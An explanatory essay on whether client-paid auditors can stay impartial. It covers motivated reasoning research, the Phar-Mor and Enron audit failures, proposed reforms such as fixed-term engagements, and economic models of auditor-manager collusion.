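# Unconscious bias and motivated reasoning among well-intentioned auditors

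## How client-paid audits work and what can bias them

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether readers can rely on them. Managers prepare the accounts and usually have reasons to make the company look healthy, since their pay often depends on the results they report. They also know far more about the business than the people who lend to it or buy its shares. A notice in the Federal Register (2017) describes the audit as a way to reduce that imbalance. Shareholders and lenders rely on audits, as do regulators, employees and suppliers who sell on credit.

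US law requires every company with publicly traded shares to hire and pay an outside auditor. This system dates from the securities laws Congress passed in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash. The company being audited is the auditor's client, and it usually chooses the auditor too. An auditor is independent if it can judge and report without being swayed by the client's interests or its own. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that independence is the only reason to have outside auditors, because without it they would merely repeat the work of the company's internal auditors.

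Psychologists, economists and accountants have long disagreed about whether an honest auditor can stay independent while being paid by the client. The same question now applies to outside evaluators who work closely with the companies whose AI systems they test.

### What the auditor signs, and for whom

American auditors check accounts against generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the shared rules for recording and presenting sales, costs, assets and debts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, can write these rules but has mostly left that to the accounting profession.

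Nearly every client wants an unqualified, or "clean", opinion. In it the auditor states that the accounts, taken as a whole, "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position and results under the accounting rules. "Material" means large enough to matter to a reader's decisions. The current wording comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has overseen US auditors since 2002. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board of directors, and promises only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Auditors test a sample of the evidence rather than checking every transaction.

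An auditor who objects to something specific can give a qualified opinion instead, and PCAOB's *AS 3105* tells the auditor to use the word "except" or "exception" to make the objection clear. In worse cases, the auditor can give an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts do not present the company fairly, or issue a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion.

In the 1990s the managers who had prepared the accounts also hired the auditor and could dismiss the firm at will. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, by Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), described this system. Audit firms competed hard for work. Some accepted a loss in the first year or two to win a client, a practice accountants call lowballing, and then had a strong motive to keep that client long enough to recover the money. Many also sold consulting to the same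 company, often at a much higher profit than the audit, so a firm that gave an unfavourable opinion could lose both contracts.

Congress changed part of this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), a committee of directors who are independent of management appoints the auditor, sets the fee, oversees the work and decides whether to keep the firm. Committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The rule covers only companies listed on an exchange. Managers at those companies no longer have the formal power to dismiss the auditor, but the company still pays the auditor and can dismiss it through the committee.

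### Phar-Mor

Phar-Mor was a chain of deep-discount drugstores that Mickey Monus started in Ohio in 1982. It grew to 300 stores, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992 after its directors learned that the accounting department had been inventing profits for years. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, who opened their article with the case, wrote that the company overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years. Gilmore, Judge and Solman (1994) put the loss at about half that in *How to Steal $500 Million*, a documentary for the American television series *Frontline*.

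At one point, Phar-Mor's accountants hid a $12 million loss from the auditors by overstating the inventory at each of 129 stores by about $93,000. A six-pack of cola that sold for $1.98 might go into the books at $2.30. The auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had won the account with a very low bid and wanted to limit their costs. They checked the inventory at four stores and told Phar-Mor months in advance which four. According to Gilmore and colleagues, Coopers accepted the inflated figures year after year, although Phar-Mor's finance chief, Pat Finn, could not support them with documents. The auditors endorsed a record profit for 1989.

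The fraud came to light outside the audit, when a travel agent showed her landlord a Phar-Mor cheque that had paid expenses for Monus's private basketball league. The landlord happened to be an investor in Phar-Mor and took the matter to the chief executive. A lawyer for Coopers later defended the firm by saying that an accountant is "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound" and that senior managers had set out to deceive the auditors. The defence is partly fair, since Phar-Mor's staff kept a second set of books, but it does not explain why Coopers gave the client the list of stores.

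In February 1996, after a five-month trial, a federal jury found Coopers liable to a group of investors for fraud. Chief Judge Ziegler (1996) reviewed the verdict that June in *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand* and let most of it stand on the ground of recklessness. The judge concluded that the jury had enough evidence to find that Coopers "recklessly represented" that it had carried out its audits to professional standards, and that audits meeting those standards would have exposed the fraud at its client. A plaintiff can prove recklessness by showing an extreme departure from ordinary care in the face of an obvious risk, without showing that the speaker knew the statement was false.

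Even so, Ziegler called the state-law claims, which required "clear and convincing" evidence, "an exceedingly close question". Ziegler also noted that a judge may not overturn a jury's verdict merely because the judge weighs the evidence differently. The judge threw out the claims based on the accounts for 1984 to 1986 because the investors had not shown that those accounts were materially wrong, regardless of any faults in the audits.

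The verdict therefore fits at least three explanations of why the audit failed. The investors argued that Gregory Finerty, the partner in charge, was eager for business: Coopers had passed him over for extra profit-sharing in 1988 for selling too little, and in 1989 he began selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. Someone in that position might suspect the stock figures and sign anyway, or might come to like and trust the client, see no need for a fifth store, and sign in good faith. Finerty's motives may also have made little difference, because a cheap audit met a determined fraud. The jury did not have to choose between these explanations, and the case is weak evidence for any of them.

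### Forming a judgement and reporting it

An auditor first forms an opinion and then expresses it. An older US standard on the PCAOB website separates these steps, allowing the auditor to express a clean opinion only after forming it on the basis of a proper audit. Bias can enter at either step, and much of the dispute over auditor independence is about at which step it matters more.

Suppose a client that would otherwise earn $12 million a year spends $10 million refitting its warehouses. Under GAAP, a company can generally spread the cost of something that will serve it for years, but must deduct ordinary repairs from profit at once. If the refit counts as repairs, this year's profit is $2 million. If the client can spread the cost evenly over five years, this year's profit is $10 million. Total profit over the five years is $50 million either way, but a manager whose bonus depends on this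 year's profit will care a great deal about which treatment is used. The evidence is mixed. An engineer's letter predicts that the refit will add five years to the life of the buildings, while the maintenance records show similar work three years in a row.

Suppose the auditor wants to keep this client. The auditor reads the engineer's letter carefully, decides that the earlier jobs were smaller and not really comparable, and concludes that the cost may be spread. The auditor believes the opinion they sign. This is self-serving bias, in which a sincere judgement leans towards what benefits the person making it or the side they work for.

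An auditor could also read the same papers, conclude that the work was repairs, and sign the clean opinion anyway for fear of losing the client. This would be deliberate misreporting, because the auditor would be stating a conclusion they don't believe.

An honest but biased auditor and a lying one both sign off on the same $10 million profit, and an investor who reads the report cannot tell which kind of auditor signed it. The working papers may not help either, because a lying auditor has every reason to write down the arguments that a biased one would find convincing. An auditor can also be partly biased and partly dishonest, for example by half suspecting what the maintenance records contain and never asking for them.

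The choice of remedy depends partly on whether auditors know that their opinions are false. An auditor who knows can weigh the fee against the likely sanction for a wrong report, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. One who sincerely believes the opinion sees much less to fear. Professional ethics has the same problem. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein noted in MIT Sloan Management Review that the American accountants' code told members not to "knowingly misrepresent facts", which does not address unknowing misrepresentation. Sanctions might still help against sincere bias if the prospect of a lawsuit makes auditors look harder before reaching a view, but whether it does is an empirical question.

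### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists usually explain bias in sincere judgements as motivated reasoning, which means gathering and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda, is the standard review of the experimental literature. Kunda defines a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of reasoning. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer, and an auditor normally has both.

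In Kunda's account, a directional goal works through ordinary thinking. People search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and combine them into new arguments where necessary. Those who want to believe that they will do well academically recall more of their successes than their failures, and may build a theory about why their personality suits them to study. They do not notice that the search was lopsided, or that they could have argued the opposite had they wanted a different conclusion. Kunda suggests that the wish may only determine which question people ask. People who ask "is this true?" tend, out of ordinary habit, to look for cases where it is. The auditor in the example may therefore find different documents when asking "can the client spread this cost?" than when asking "must the client charge it now?"

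People can reason their way to the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. In Kunda's words, they try to build a justification that "would persuade a dispassionate observer". If the $10 million had gone on last year's electricity, no engineer's letter would help, and an auditor who approved spreading the cost would almost certainly be misreporting on purpose. Motivated reasoning needs ambiguity, meaning room in the evidence or the standards for more than one defensible conclusion. Audits involve plenty of ambiguity. The PCAOB requires auditors to list matters that involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment", and expects to see at least one in most audits.

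Phar-Mor's chief executive, David Shapira, may be an example of the limit. In November 1990 a secretary mistakenly faxed him the true figures. Finn told him that they were preliminary and needed adjustments, and Shapira, a major shareholder, apparently accepted this without an independent check. Gilmore and colleagues observe that a cynic might think Shapira believed Finn because he wanted to. Finn's excuse, though thin, supplied the necessary reason. Coopers sued, claiming that Shapira either knew of the fraud or was reckless in not knowing, so there is uncertainty about the chief executive as well as the auditors.

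On this account, good intentions do little to prevent bias. Kunda describes experiments by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people judged research more harshly when it contradicted their views. Telling them to be objective made no difference, but asking them how they would have judged the same study if its results had gone the other way removed the effect. In other experiments, people who expected to have to justify their judgements reasoned more carefully, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. Auditors might benefit similarly, since they document their reasoning and expect reviewers to read it, but the people in those experiments had no stake in the answer. Kunda says explicitly that the results do not show what happens when someone wants to be accurate and also wants a particular conclusion.

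Kunda thought the case for biased reasoning was strong but called the evidence for this mechanism "by no means ironclad", and later findings have been mixed. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that selective memory, which was central to Kunda's account, is a small and variable effect. The clearest finding is that people evaluate information more favourably when it suits them. This bias seems stronger when information is ambiguous, and feedback or rewards for accuracy reduce it somewhat.

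Hutmacher and colleagues also stress a problem this research has had from the start, which is that people often already believe what they want to be true, and either the belief or the desire could produce the same slanted judgement. Familiarity, the closeness to a client that builds up through repeated work and personal contact, makes the two hard to separate in auditors. An auditor who has found a client's accounts sound for five years has some reason to trust them in the sixth, and by then probably also wants them to be sound. A lenient decision that year could come from the client's record or from the auditor's wish, and it would take a fairly careful experiment to tell which.

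Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argue that when clients pay their auditors, unconscious bias makes impartiality impossible even for honest auditors. Economists who model auditing respond that independence depends on the rewards and penalties an auditor faces. Others, many of them in the profession, accept that this arrangement puts pressure on auditors but think professional norms and safeguards can contain it.

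## The behavioural case that honest auditors cannot stay impartial

MIT Sloan Management Review published the article by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein in its summer 1997 issue under the label "Opinion". Bazerman and Loewenstein studied human judgement, and Morgan was a certified public accountant working towards a doctorate. They ran no new experiment for the article but applied existing psychological research to the way American companies hired their auditors. They considered it naive to think that auditors reach a fair judgement and can go wrong only when reporting it, so that appeals to conscience and threats of punishment might keep the report honest. They found this view in the profession's ethics code and in a 1984 Supreme Court opinion, in which Chief Justice Warren Burger demanded "total independence from the client at all times".

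### The argument in steps

In its authors' terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. Readers can rely on an audit only if the auditor can "form and express an opinion without bias".
2. Clients hire, pay and can dismiss their auditors, who therefore gain from giving a favourable opinion.
3. When people have an interest in a judgement, that judgement is likely to be "unconsciously and powerfully biased" in line with the interest.
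4. The bias comes from "selective sifting" of the information. People do not intend it or notice it in themselves, and they cannot remove it when someone asks or pays them to.
5. Several features of the auditor's relationship with the client make the bias stronger.
6. Therefore, under the current arrangements, it is "psychologically impossible" for auditors to stay objective, and some audits will fail "even with the most honest auditors".

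Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that clients pay auditors and that readers want unbiased opinions, so the argument depends on the psychological evidence. This comes mainly from experiments in which people took opposing sides in a lawsuit over a road accident and predicted what a judge would award. The argument's proponents counted about six such studies, with hundreds of participants, and called them "a close analogy" to auditing. Participants' predictions favoured their own side even though they had nothing to gain from slanting them, which suggested to the proponents that identifying with a side is enough to cause bias.

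Loewenstein told an SEC hearing in July 2000 that auditors have much more material to sift than participants in the experiments on plaintiffs and defendants had, which gives bias more opportunity to affect their judgment. The analogy is looser in another respect, because a plaintiff's role is to want the plaintiff to win, while an auditor's role is to be neutral. The experiments cannot show how much protection a duty of neutrality gives.

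### Five conditions that make the bias worse

The people harmed by a bad audit are statistical victims, meaning that nobody can identify them when the auditor decides. If the accounts are too optimistic, thousands of shareholders may each lose a little, and the auditor will never meet most of them. But the auditor knows the finance director whose bonus depends on the result. In their written testimony to the SEC, *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein (2000) added that auditors often socialise with the people they audit, and that few people like the prospect of writing a negative report on a friend.

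Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, explain the effect by a lack of sympathy. Sympathy might restrain auditors' self-interest, but they are unlikely to feel it for investors they don't know. Moore and Loewenstein give the example of a hospital administrator, who will probably find it easier to keep a policy that leads to some unnecessary treatment than a doctor will find it to prescribe doubtful surgery to a patient.

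The harm from an unfavourable opinion also comes sooner. The auditor may lose a friend, a contract or a job within weeks, while the harm from a false clean opinion may take years to appear, if it ever does. Discounting means giving less weight to a harm because it lies in the future. Suppose an honest opinion would cost an audit firm $1 million in fees now, and a false one carries a 5 per cent chance of a $30 million penalty in five years. The expected penalty is $1.5 million, so a firm that ignored the delay would give the honest opinion. A firm that discounted the future at 10 per cent a year would value that expected penalty at about $930,000 today, so it would give the false opinion.

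Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. Moore and colleagues point out that people choosing between a certain loss and a chance of a larger one tend to gamble. An auditor facing a sure loss of income and standing may therefore risk a worse penalty later, even without discounting that penalty for being in the future.

Auditors also return to the same client year after year, and a company's finances usually deteriorate slowly. The 1997 paper suggested that auditors "may unknowingly adapt to small imperfections". Suppose a client sets aside 5 per cent of its credit sales for customers who will not pay, and trims this by half a percentage point each year. Each change looks minor, but after six years the client is setting aside only 2 per cent. An auditor who compares each year's accounts with the previous year's could miss this, even with no wish to please anyone. The drift favours the client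 because managers usually propose the changes, and they usually want higher profits.

Bazerman and Loewenstein wrote a second well-known article with Don Moore, "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits", for Harvard Business Review in 2002. According to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin, the article describes familiarity as a reluctance to harm people one knows, especially paying clients. Closeness to a client may therefore make problems harder for an auditor to see and more unpleasant to report.

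Ambiguity lets an auditor find a respectable reason for the answer that suits the client. Martin's summary mentions two signs of how ambiguous accounting is. In an annual Money magazine survey, 30 to 50 tax professionals worked on the same hypothetical tax return and came up with a wide range of answers. In another survey, 67 per cent of audit partners said they negotiated with at least half of their clients over how to account for various items. These findings suggest that auditors have a choice of answers quite often, but they aren't evidence of bias, since honest professionals can disagree in both directions and the auditor may win the negotiation.

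"Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits" (2002) argues that stricter accounting rules would help little, because research shows that even slight ambiguity is enough to produce bias. That may be right, but stricter rules could still limit the size of the bias. In the earlier example of the warehouse refit, the auditor could defend a profit of either $2 million or $10 million. If the rules allowed only figures between $2 million and $3 million, even a badly biased auditor would do much less damage.

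Finally, the 1997 article says that people have a remarkable ability to mislead themselves about trade-offs. An auditor who has come to believe the engineer's letter about the refit does not feel torn between the client and the investors, because the accounts look right and nobody seems to lose. The article cites research for statistical victims, delayed harms and gradual change, but not specifically for this condition or for ambiguity.

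Moore and Loewenstein later proposed a mechanism. They argue that self-interest tends to work automatically, quickly and largely outside awareness, while working out one's professional duty takes slow, deliberate thought. People have less capacity to override the automatic response when their minds are busy. In an experiment they cite by Shiv and Fedorikhin, people memorising a two-digit number were much more likely to choose fruit salad over cake than those memorising seven digits. An auditor working late before a deadline might similarly be slower to question a convenient conclusion, but an experiment on snack choices is weak evidence about audit opinions. Moore and Loewenstein accept that their account does not fit every conflict of interest or every person.

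### Distorted beliefs and discounted harms

Ambiguity, self-deception and gradual adaptation affect what the auditor believes about the accounts, as does the selective reading of evidence, on which the whole argument rests. Gradual adaptation can happen even when the auditor has no preferred conclusion. Discounting and statistical victims affect how much the auditor cares about the harm if the accounts are wrong.

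An auditor who misreports deliberately may give full weight to next year's fee, little weight to investors they will never meet, and even less to a lawsuit that may come in five years. Economists can describe that choice with standard tools. An unconscious process is needed only to explain how an auditor's beliefs become distorted, so the conclusion about honest auditors has to rest on the conditions that distort belief.

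One possible reply is that how much auditors care about a harm affects what they believe. If an error seems unlikely to hurt anyone in particular, an auditor has less reason to want the right answer and is more easily swayed by the wish for a convenient one. This is plausible, and is probably what was meant by the claim that these conditions exacerbate the bias. But the finding cited for that claim is that people are more willing to help, and less willing to hurt, someone they can identify. It would take a different experiment to show that people also read documents less accurately when the victims are anonymous.

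### Moral seduction

In 2006 Moore and colleagues used the term "moral seduction" for the gradual build-up of pressures that bias professionals' conclusions without their noticing. Their theory keeps the psychological account from 1997 and adds detail about the setting in which auditors work.

Moore and colleagues also cite experiments by Diekmann and others in which people were more cautious about favouring themselves when they had to make a proposal than when they only had to approve or reject someone else's. Auditors are in the second position, since the client prepares the accounts and the auditor decides whether they comply with the rules. An auditor who had to calculate the warehouse company's profit from scratch might well arrive at $2 million, but one who is given a figure of $10 million and an engineer's letter only has to decide whether that figure is acceptable.

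Dan Goldwasser, a lawyer who represented about 125 accounting firms, made a similar observation at the SEC hearing in July 2000. He said that if a finance chief with stock options makes an accounting judgement, the outside auditor will only review it for reasonableness. But he drew the opposite conclusion, that audit firms should be free to make some of these judgements for their clients.

Accounts can favour the client even when the auditor is unbiased. If two treatments are both defensible and the client always proposes the more flattering one, an impartial auditor who approves anything defensible will sign accounts that are too flattering on average. An investigator who found this pattern could not attribute it to motivated reasoning without further evidence.

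People tend to reason more carefully when they know in advance that they must justify a judgement, but Moore and colleagues argue that this works best when people cannot easily guess what their audience thinks. If they know what the audience wants, they drift towards it and look for reasons to agree. Once they have decided, they look for reasons to defend the decision. Auditors mostly answer to clients who want a clean opinion and to partners who want to bill more hours.

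*The Psychology Behind Good Judgment*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a 2002 study by T. Jeffrey Wilks in which auditors judged whether a hypothetical company could stay in business. Their judgements were closer to the partner's when they knew the partner's opinion before they evaluated the evidence. Because this influence came from a superior within the firm, a strict partner could presumably make junior auditors more cautious.

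Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards. Senior people at the firm overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Moore and colleagues conclude that such groups need legal protection. The case also suggests that someone at Andersen could still see the problem, which counts against the view that nobody inside a firm paid by its clients can judge impartially.

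The best-known part of the theory is escalation of commitment, in which people defend an earlier decision by accepting something worse later. Moore and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary audit over four years. In the first year, the auditor accepts a practice that the rules barely allow. In the second, the client slightly exceeds what the rules allow, and the auditor doesn't object because doing so would cast doubt on the previous year's decision. In the third, the auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will correct the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are working together to hide what they have done.

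At first the auditor leans towards the client, perhaps sincerely, but later the auditor is protecting their own record and knows that the accounts are wrong. Heavy penalties may then do harm as well as good, because confessing brings certain and immediate punishment, while a cover-up may never be discovered. Moore and Loewenstein describe another route to escalation, in which people infer what kind of person they are from their own past behaviour. In a 1966 experiment by Freedman and Fraser, Californian homeowners either signed a petition or put a small sign in their window. Two weeks later, those who had displayed the sign were far more willing than other people to have a large, ugly billboard in their yard.

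The four-year story is a hypothesis about how Andersen might have come to approve Enron's accounts. Moore and colleagues did not reconstruct what Andersen's auditors thought each year. Scandals are also a poor test of the theory, because by the time investigators arrive, the cover-up is under way and the people they find are lying, whatever they believed at the start. The theory predicts that sudden jumps into clear violation should be rare. It also implies that a new auditor, who has no earlier decision to defend, should be stricter than a long-serving one, all else equal.

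### How far the word "impossible" is justified

Researchers who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial have not been consistent about whether impartiality is impossible. In 1997 they called it "impossible under current institutional arrangements", but concluded the same article by writing that auditors "may be unable" to overcome biases that tip "marginal decisions" towards the client. In 2006 Moore and colleagues wrote "virtually impossible". In *Accounting's Big Lie*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) quotes Moore as calling the idea that the current system allows truly independent audits "laughably implausible".

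At the hearing in July 2000, Bazerman testified that true independence is no longer possible once an auditor has an incentive to keep the client. A commissioner named Carey was troubled by the suggestion that no audit is independent, and asked about it. According to the SEC transcript, Loewenstein answered, "I wouldn't characterize my view that an independent audit is impossible", but said existing arrangements made it "very likely that many audits are not impartial". He then added that the extreme version was not far from his own views. Yet in their written testimony for the same proceedings, he and Bazerman called independence "impossible even among honest and well-intentioned auditors".

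The claim that no client-paid auditor can be impartial is much stronger than the claim that their judgements favour the client on average. Suppose 100 auditors with no stake examine the warehouse refit and 40 of them let the company spread the cost. Another 100, paid by the client, examine the same papers and 55 allow it. Payment has raised the approval rate by 15 percentage points, which is a serious bias. But 45 of the paid auditors still refused, and most of the 55 would probably have agreed without the payment. An experiment that compares groups in this way can show that payment biases judgements on average, but not that it biases every auditor.

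A defender of the stronger claim could argue that an auditor who approves sound accounts is still partial if they would have approved unsound ones for the same client. This definition of impartiality is reasonable, and Moore and colleagues use a similarly strict one when they write that no goal except accuracy may affect an auditor's report. It makes impartiality harder to achieve, but an average still cannot show that every auditor fails the test. The premises of the 1997 argument are also about what people tend to do and what is likely, so they cannot establish that impartiality is impossible.

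Bazerman's best analogy supports the weaker claim. The commissioners kept asking for a single audit that consulting work had tainted, and Bazerman replied that no one can name a particular person whom cigarettes killed, although cigarettes certainly kill people. This is a good answer to the demand for a single proven case. But smoking raises the rate of disease without making every smoker ill, and researchers learned this by comparing smokers with non-smokers. The equivalent for auditing would be to compare audits done under different arrangements.

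In *Summary of Intended Public Testimony*, addressed to the SEC, Kleinmuntz (2000) accepted that individual auditors can favour their own interests without knowing it, but doubted that this would necessarily change the final audit opinion. Kleinmuntz, an expert on business decisions, disclosed consulting work for three large audit firms and for the profession's main association. Participants in the lawsuit experiments had read 27 pages and negotiated for half an hour, usually with less than $10 at stake. An audit takes a team weeks or months, and others review its work, so there are many chances to correct an early mistake.

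Review should be good at catching random errors, since a second reader is unlikely to make the same mistake. Bias is harder to catch when reviewers share the motive behind it, and they often work for the same firm and want to keep the same client. Still, the objection shows that bias in every auditor does not imply bias in every audit. How much bias remains after review is an empirical question.

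The case for reform does not depend on proving that honest auditors can never stay impartial. A small average bias could be costly across thousands of companies, and investors cannot tell which audits it affected. In *How can we prevent another Enron, or worse?*, Moore and Bazerman (2012) argue that even slightly reducing the chance of another such scandal would justify costly and disruptive change.

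### Why training, moral appeals and sanctions seem inadequate

Bazerman and Loewenstein told the SEC in 2000 to "forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions." An appeal to conscience asks people to stop doing what they know is wrong, but biased auditors don't know they are doing anything wrong. Training seems to fail for a related reason. Participants in the lawsuit experiments who were taught about self-serving bias expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. Loewenstein added at the hearing that there was no evidence that professional training reduces the bias, and that lawyers, judges and union negotiators show it too.

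Moore and colleagues do not favour telling investors about the conflict either. They cite evidence that people struggle to discount advice even when they know it is biased, and that advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing their interest.

Bazerman and Loewenstein make two arguments against sanctions. The first is that a threat cannot deter people from something they do not know they are doing. The second is that penalties are too remote and uncertain to outweigh immediate rewards, which applies equally to people who know what they are doing. Their main example supports only the second argument. In January 2000, news broke that partners at the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers held investments in companies the firm audited. The partners had been warned in advance that regulators would look closely at their portfolios, yet few complied. Bazerman and Loewenstein call the rule against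 such holdings "straightforward and unambiguous". Breaking such a rule involves no slanted reading of ambiguous information, so the episode is poor evidence for unconscious bias.

At the hearing, Carey objected that auditors spend years earning their qualifications and can never work again if they lose their reputation, while laboratory participants risk nothing comparable. Loewenstein answered that losing a licence would seem even more remote to most auditors than scrutiny had seemed to the PricewaterhouseCoopers partners. Moore and colleagues grant that audit firms have an interest in avoiding lawsuits, but doubt that it outweighs the immediate rewards of pleasing a client. They also note that an individual auditor's career may depend on one client even when the firm's survival does not.

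The authors later softened their position. According to Martin, the 2002 article recommends education to help auditors understand unconscious bias, though two years earlier the authors had advised forgetting about training. The two positions are compatible if education makes auditors accept outside constraints without correcting their own judgement, but that is much less than people usually expect of training.

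In 2004 Moore and Loewenstein conceded further that deterrence might work if the penalties were severe and carried moral condemnation. They described a study of a day-care centre that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Moore and Loewenstein also suggested that training might make professional duty as automatic as self-interest, though they admitted that researchers know little about how to do this. These concessions leave the claim that sanctions and training are not enough by themselves, which is easier to defend than the position of 2000.

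### The reforms the authors propose

The authors would rather remove the auditor's reasons for wanting a favourable result. In 1997 they listed options without choosing between them, including a ban on selling other services to audit clients, outside bodies that would appoint auditors or set their fees, and audits by government agencies. The 2002 and 2006 proposals are more definite.

Under the proposed reforms, auditors would perform only audits. Moore and colleagues report that by 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66 per cent of their revenue and 70 per cent of their profits from other services. According to Moore and Bazerman, Andersen was collecting some $27 million in consulting fees from Enron. Auditors would also be barred from taking jobs with clients, since someone who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it. The 2002 article suggests a ban of at least five years.

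A client would hire an audit firm for a fixed term, perhaps five years, at a fee settled at the start, and could not dismiss it during that time or rehire it afterwards. This removes the threat of losing the account over an unfavourable opinion. It also interrupts escalation, because the next firm has no past decisions to defend and some reason to scrutinise its predecessor's. Critics reply that a new auditor does not know the business. One company that had kept the same accounting firm for 129 years opposed the idea before the PCAOB, arguing that teaching a new firm about its systems every ten years would be expensive. Moore and colleagues think a cosy relationship is at least as dangerous as an unfamiliar one, but concede that the research on compulsory rotation is mixed. Rotation also leaves auditors looking for new clients, and a reputation for leniency might help them find some.

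Moore and colleagues recommend that auditors make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's, which follows from the experiments on approving other people's proposals. They also recommend that the board's audit committee choose the auditor, which US rules already required of listed companies by then.

Joshua Ronen has proposed an alternative that would rely less on regulation. Instead of having to commission audits, companies would have to buy insurance against lawsuits over inaccurate accounts. The insurer would hire the auditor, and investors could judge from the premium how far the insurer trusted the accounts. The auditor would still have an interest in pleasing its client, but that client would now be a company that loses money when accounts turn out to be false.

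None of these reforms depends on whether the bias is unconscious. An auditor who cannot lose the client has less reason to misread the evidence or to lie about it. A regulator could therefore adopt all the reforms without settling the psychological dispute, but any later improvement in audits would not show which explanation was right.

Moore and colleagues doubted that Congress would go that far, because accounting firms have a concentrated interest in the rules while millions of investors each have a small one, so the firms usually win until a scandal causes public anger. In 2000 the SEC proposed to restrict the non-audit services that auditors could sell. The major firms lobbied against it, 46 members of Congress wrote or telephoned to question the plan, and the SEC settled for making companies disclose the fees. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the SEC a letter, written by Andersen's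 lead partner on the Enron account, that praised Andersen's double role as auditor and consultant. After Enron collapsed, the first draft of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required companies to change audit firms, but the final version only required the lead partner to rotate.

In a reply to the 2006 article, the accounting researcher Mark Nelson argued that the profession deserved more trust and that reformers should collect more data first. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

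## The economic case that independence depends on rewards and penalties

Economists who model auditing assume that auditors know roughly how each possible report would affect them, and that they choose the one they expect to serve them best. On this view, auditors report honestly when they expect to benefit most from doing so. *The Theory of Auditing Economics* (Ye, 2023) surveys this research and describes the people in its models as "economic agents maximizing utilities". Utility measures how much someone values an outcome. Because auditors cannot be sure what will follow from a report, the models assume they maximise expected utility, an average over the possible outcomes that gives more weight to the more likely ones.

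Economists expect auditors to lie whenever the fees outweigh the penalties. They defend the existing system because they think the penalties are usually larger, so their argument doesn't require auditors to be good people.

### The auditor and the manager as players in a game

Rick Antle, an accounting researcher, brought this approach to auditing in *The Auditor as an Economic Agent* (1982) and took it further in *Auditor Independence* (1984). In his model, an owner hires a manager to run a company and an auditor to check what the manager reports. The manager and the auditor each maximise their own expected utility, and the owner cannot watch either closely. The owner can write contracts that give each a reason to behave, but the manager and the auditor may do better by colluding.

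Suppose a manager and an auditor each report last year's profit to the owner, who compares the reports. If both reports are true, each person earns $10,000. If only one is true, the person who wrote it earns $10,000 and the other gets nothing. If both inflate the profit by the same amount, the owner believes them and pays each $12,000. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing their report while the other's stays the same. But telling the same lie is also a Nash equilibrium, and both of them prefer it. Neither needs a bribe to lie if each expects the other to inflate the profit by the same amount.

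Arya and Glover showed in *Maintaining Auditor Independence* that the owner in Antle's model can prevent this collusion at almost no cost. *Auditor Independence Revisited* (Arya and Glover, 2014) explains that the owner does this by giving the client a reason to admit disobedience, so that the auditor cannot trust the client to keep quiet.

A simplified version works in the example. The owner offers the manager an extra $1,000 for privately admitting to an inflated report, and pays the auditor nothing for backing a report the manager has admitted is inflated. A manager who inflates the profit does better by admitting it, whatever the auditor does: the manager gets $13,000 instead of $12,000 if the auditor lied too, and $1,000 instead of nothing if the auditor told the truth. The auditor can work this out and expects either a true report from the manager or an admission. In both cases a lying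 auditor earns nothing and an honest one earns $10,000, so the auditor tells the truth. The manager can work that out too, and reports truthfully because a true report earns $10,000 and a false one with an admission earns only $1,000. The owner therefore never has to pay the reward.

For the mechanism to work, each player need only avoid any option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other player does, and expect the other player to do the same. Arya and Glover took their result as a reason to believe that real institutions, such as the courts, can keep auditors independent "with relative ease".

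That is a large extrapolation from a three-person model. The owner needs evidence about the client's conduct that does not depend on the auditor's conduct. Arya and Glover argue that auditing meets this condition because auditors, unlike other accountants, do not help to structure the client's transactions, and because regulators can investigate. Their argument does not cover an auditor who also sells the client advice on its deals. The larger limitation is that managers can admit only to what they know they have done. If the manager and the auditor of the warehouse company both sincerely think that the refit was an investment, neither has anything to confess or any reason to distrust the other.

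*Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu, 1994) stays closer to how auditors work. Clients seldom pay auditors a bonus for finding problems. They pay a flat fee, and auditors who miss something risk legal penalties. Acemoglu wanted to explain this arrangement, and also how collusion could survive without enforceable bribes.

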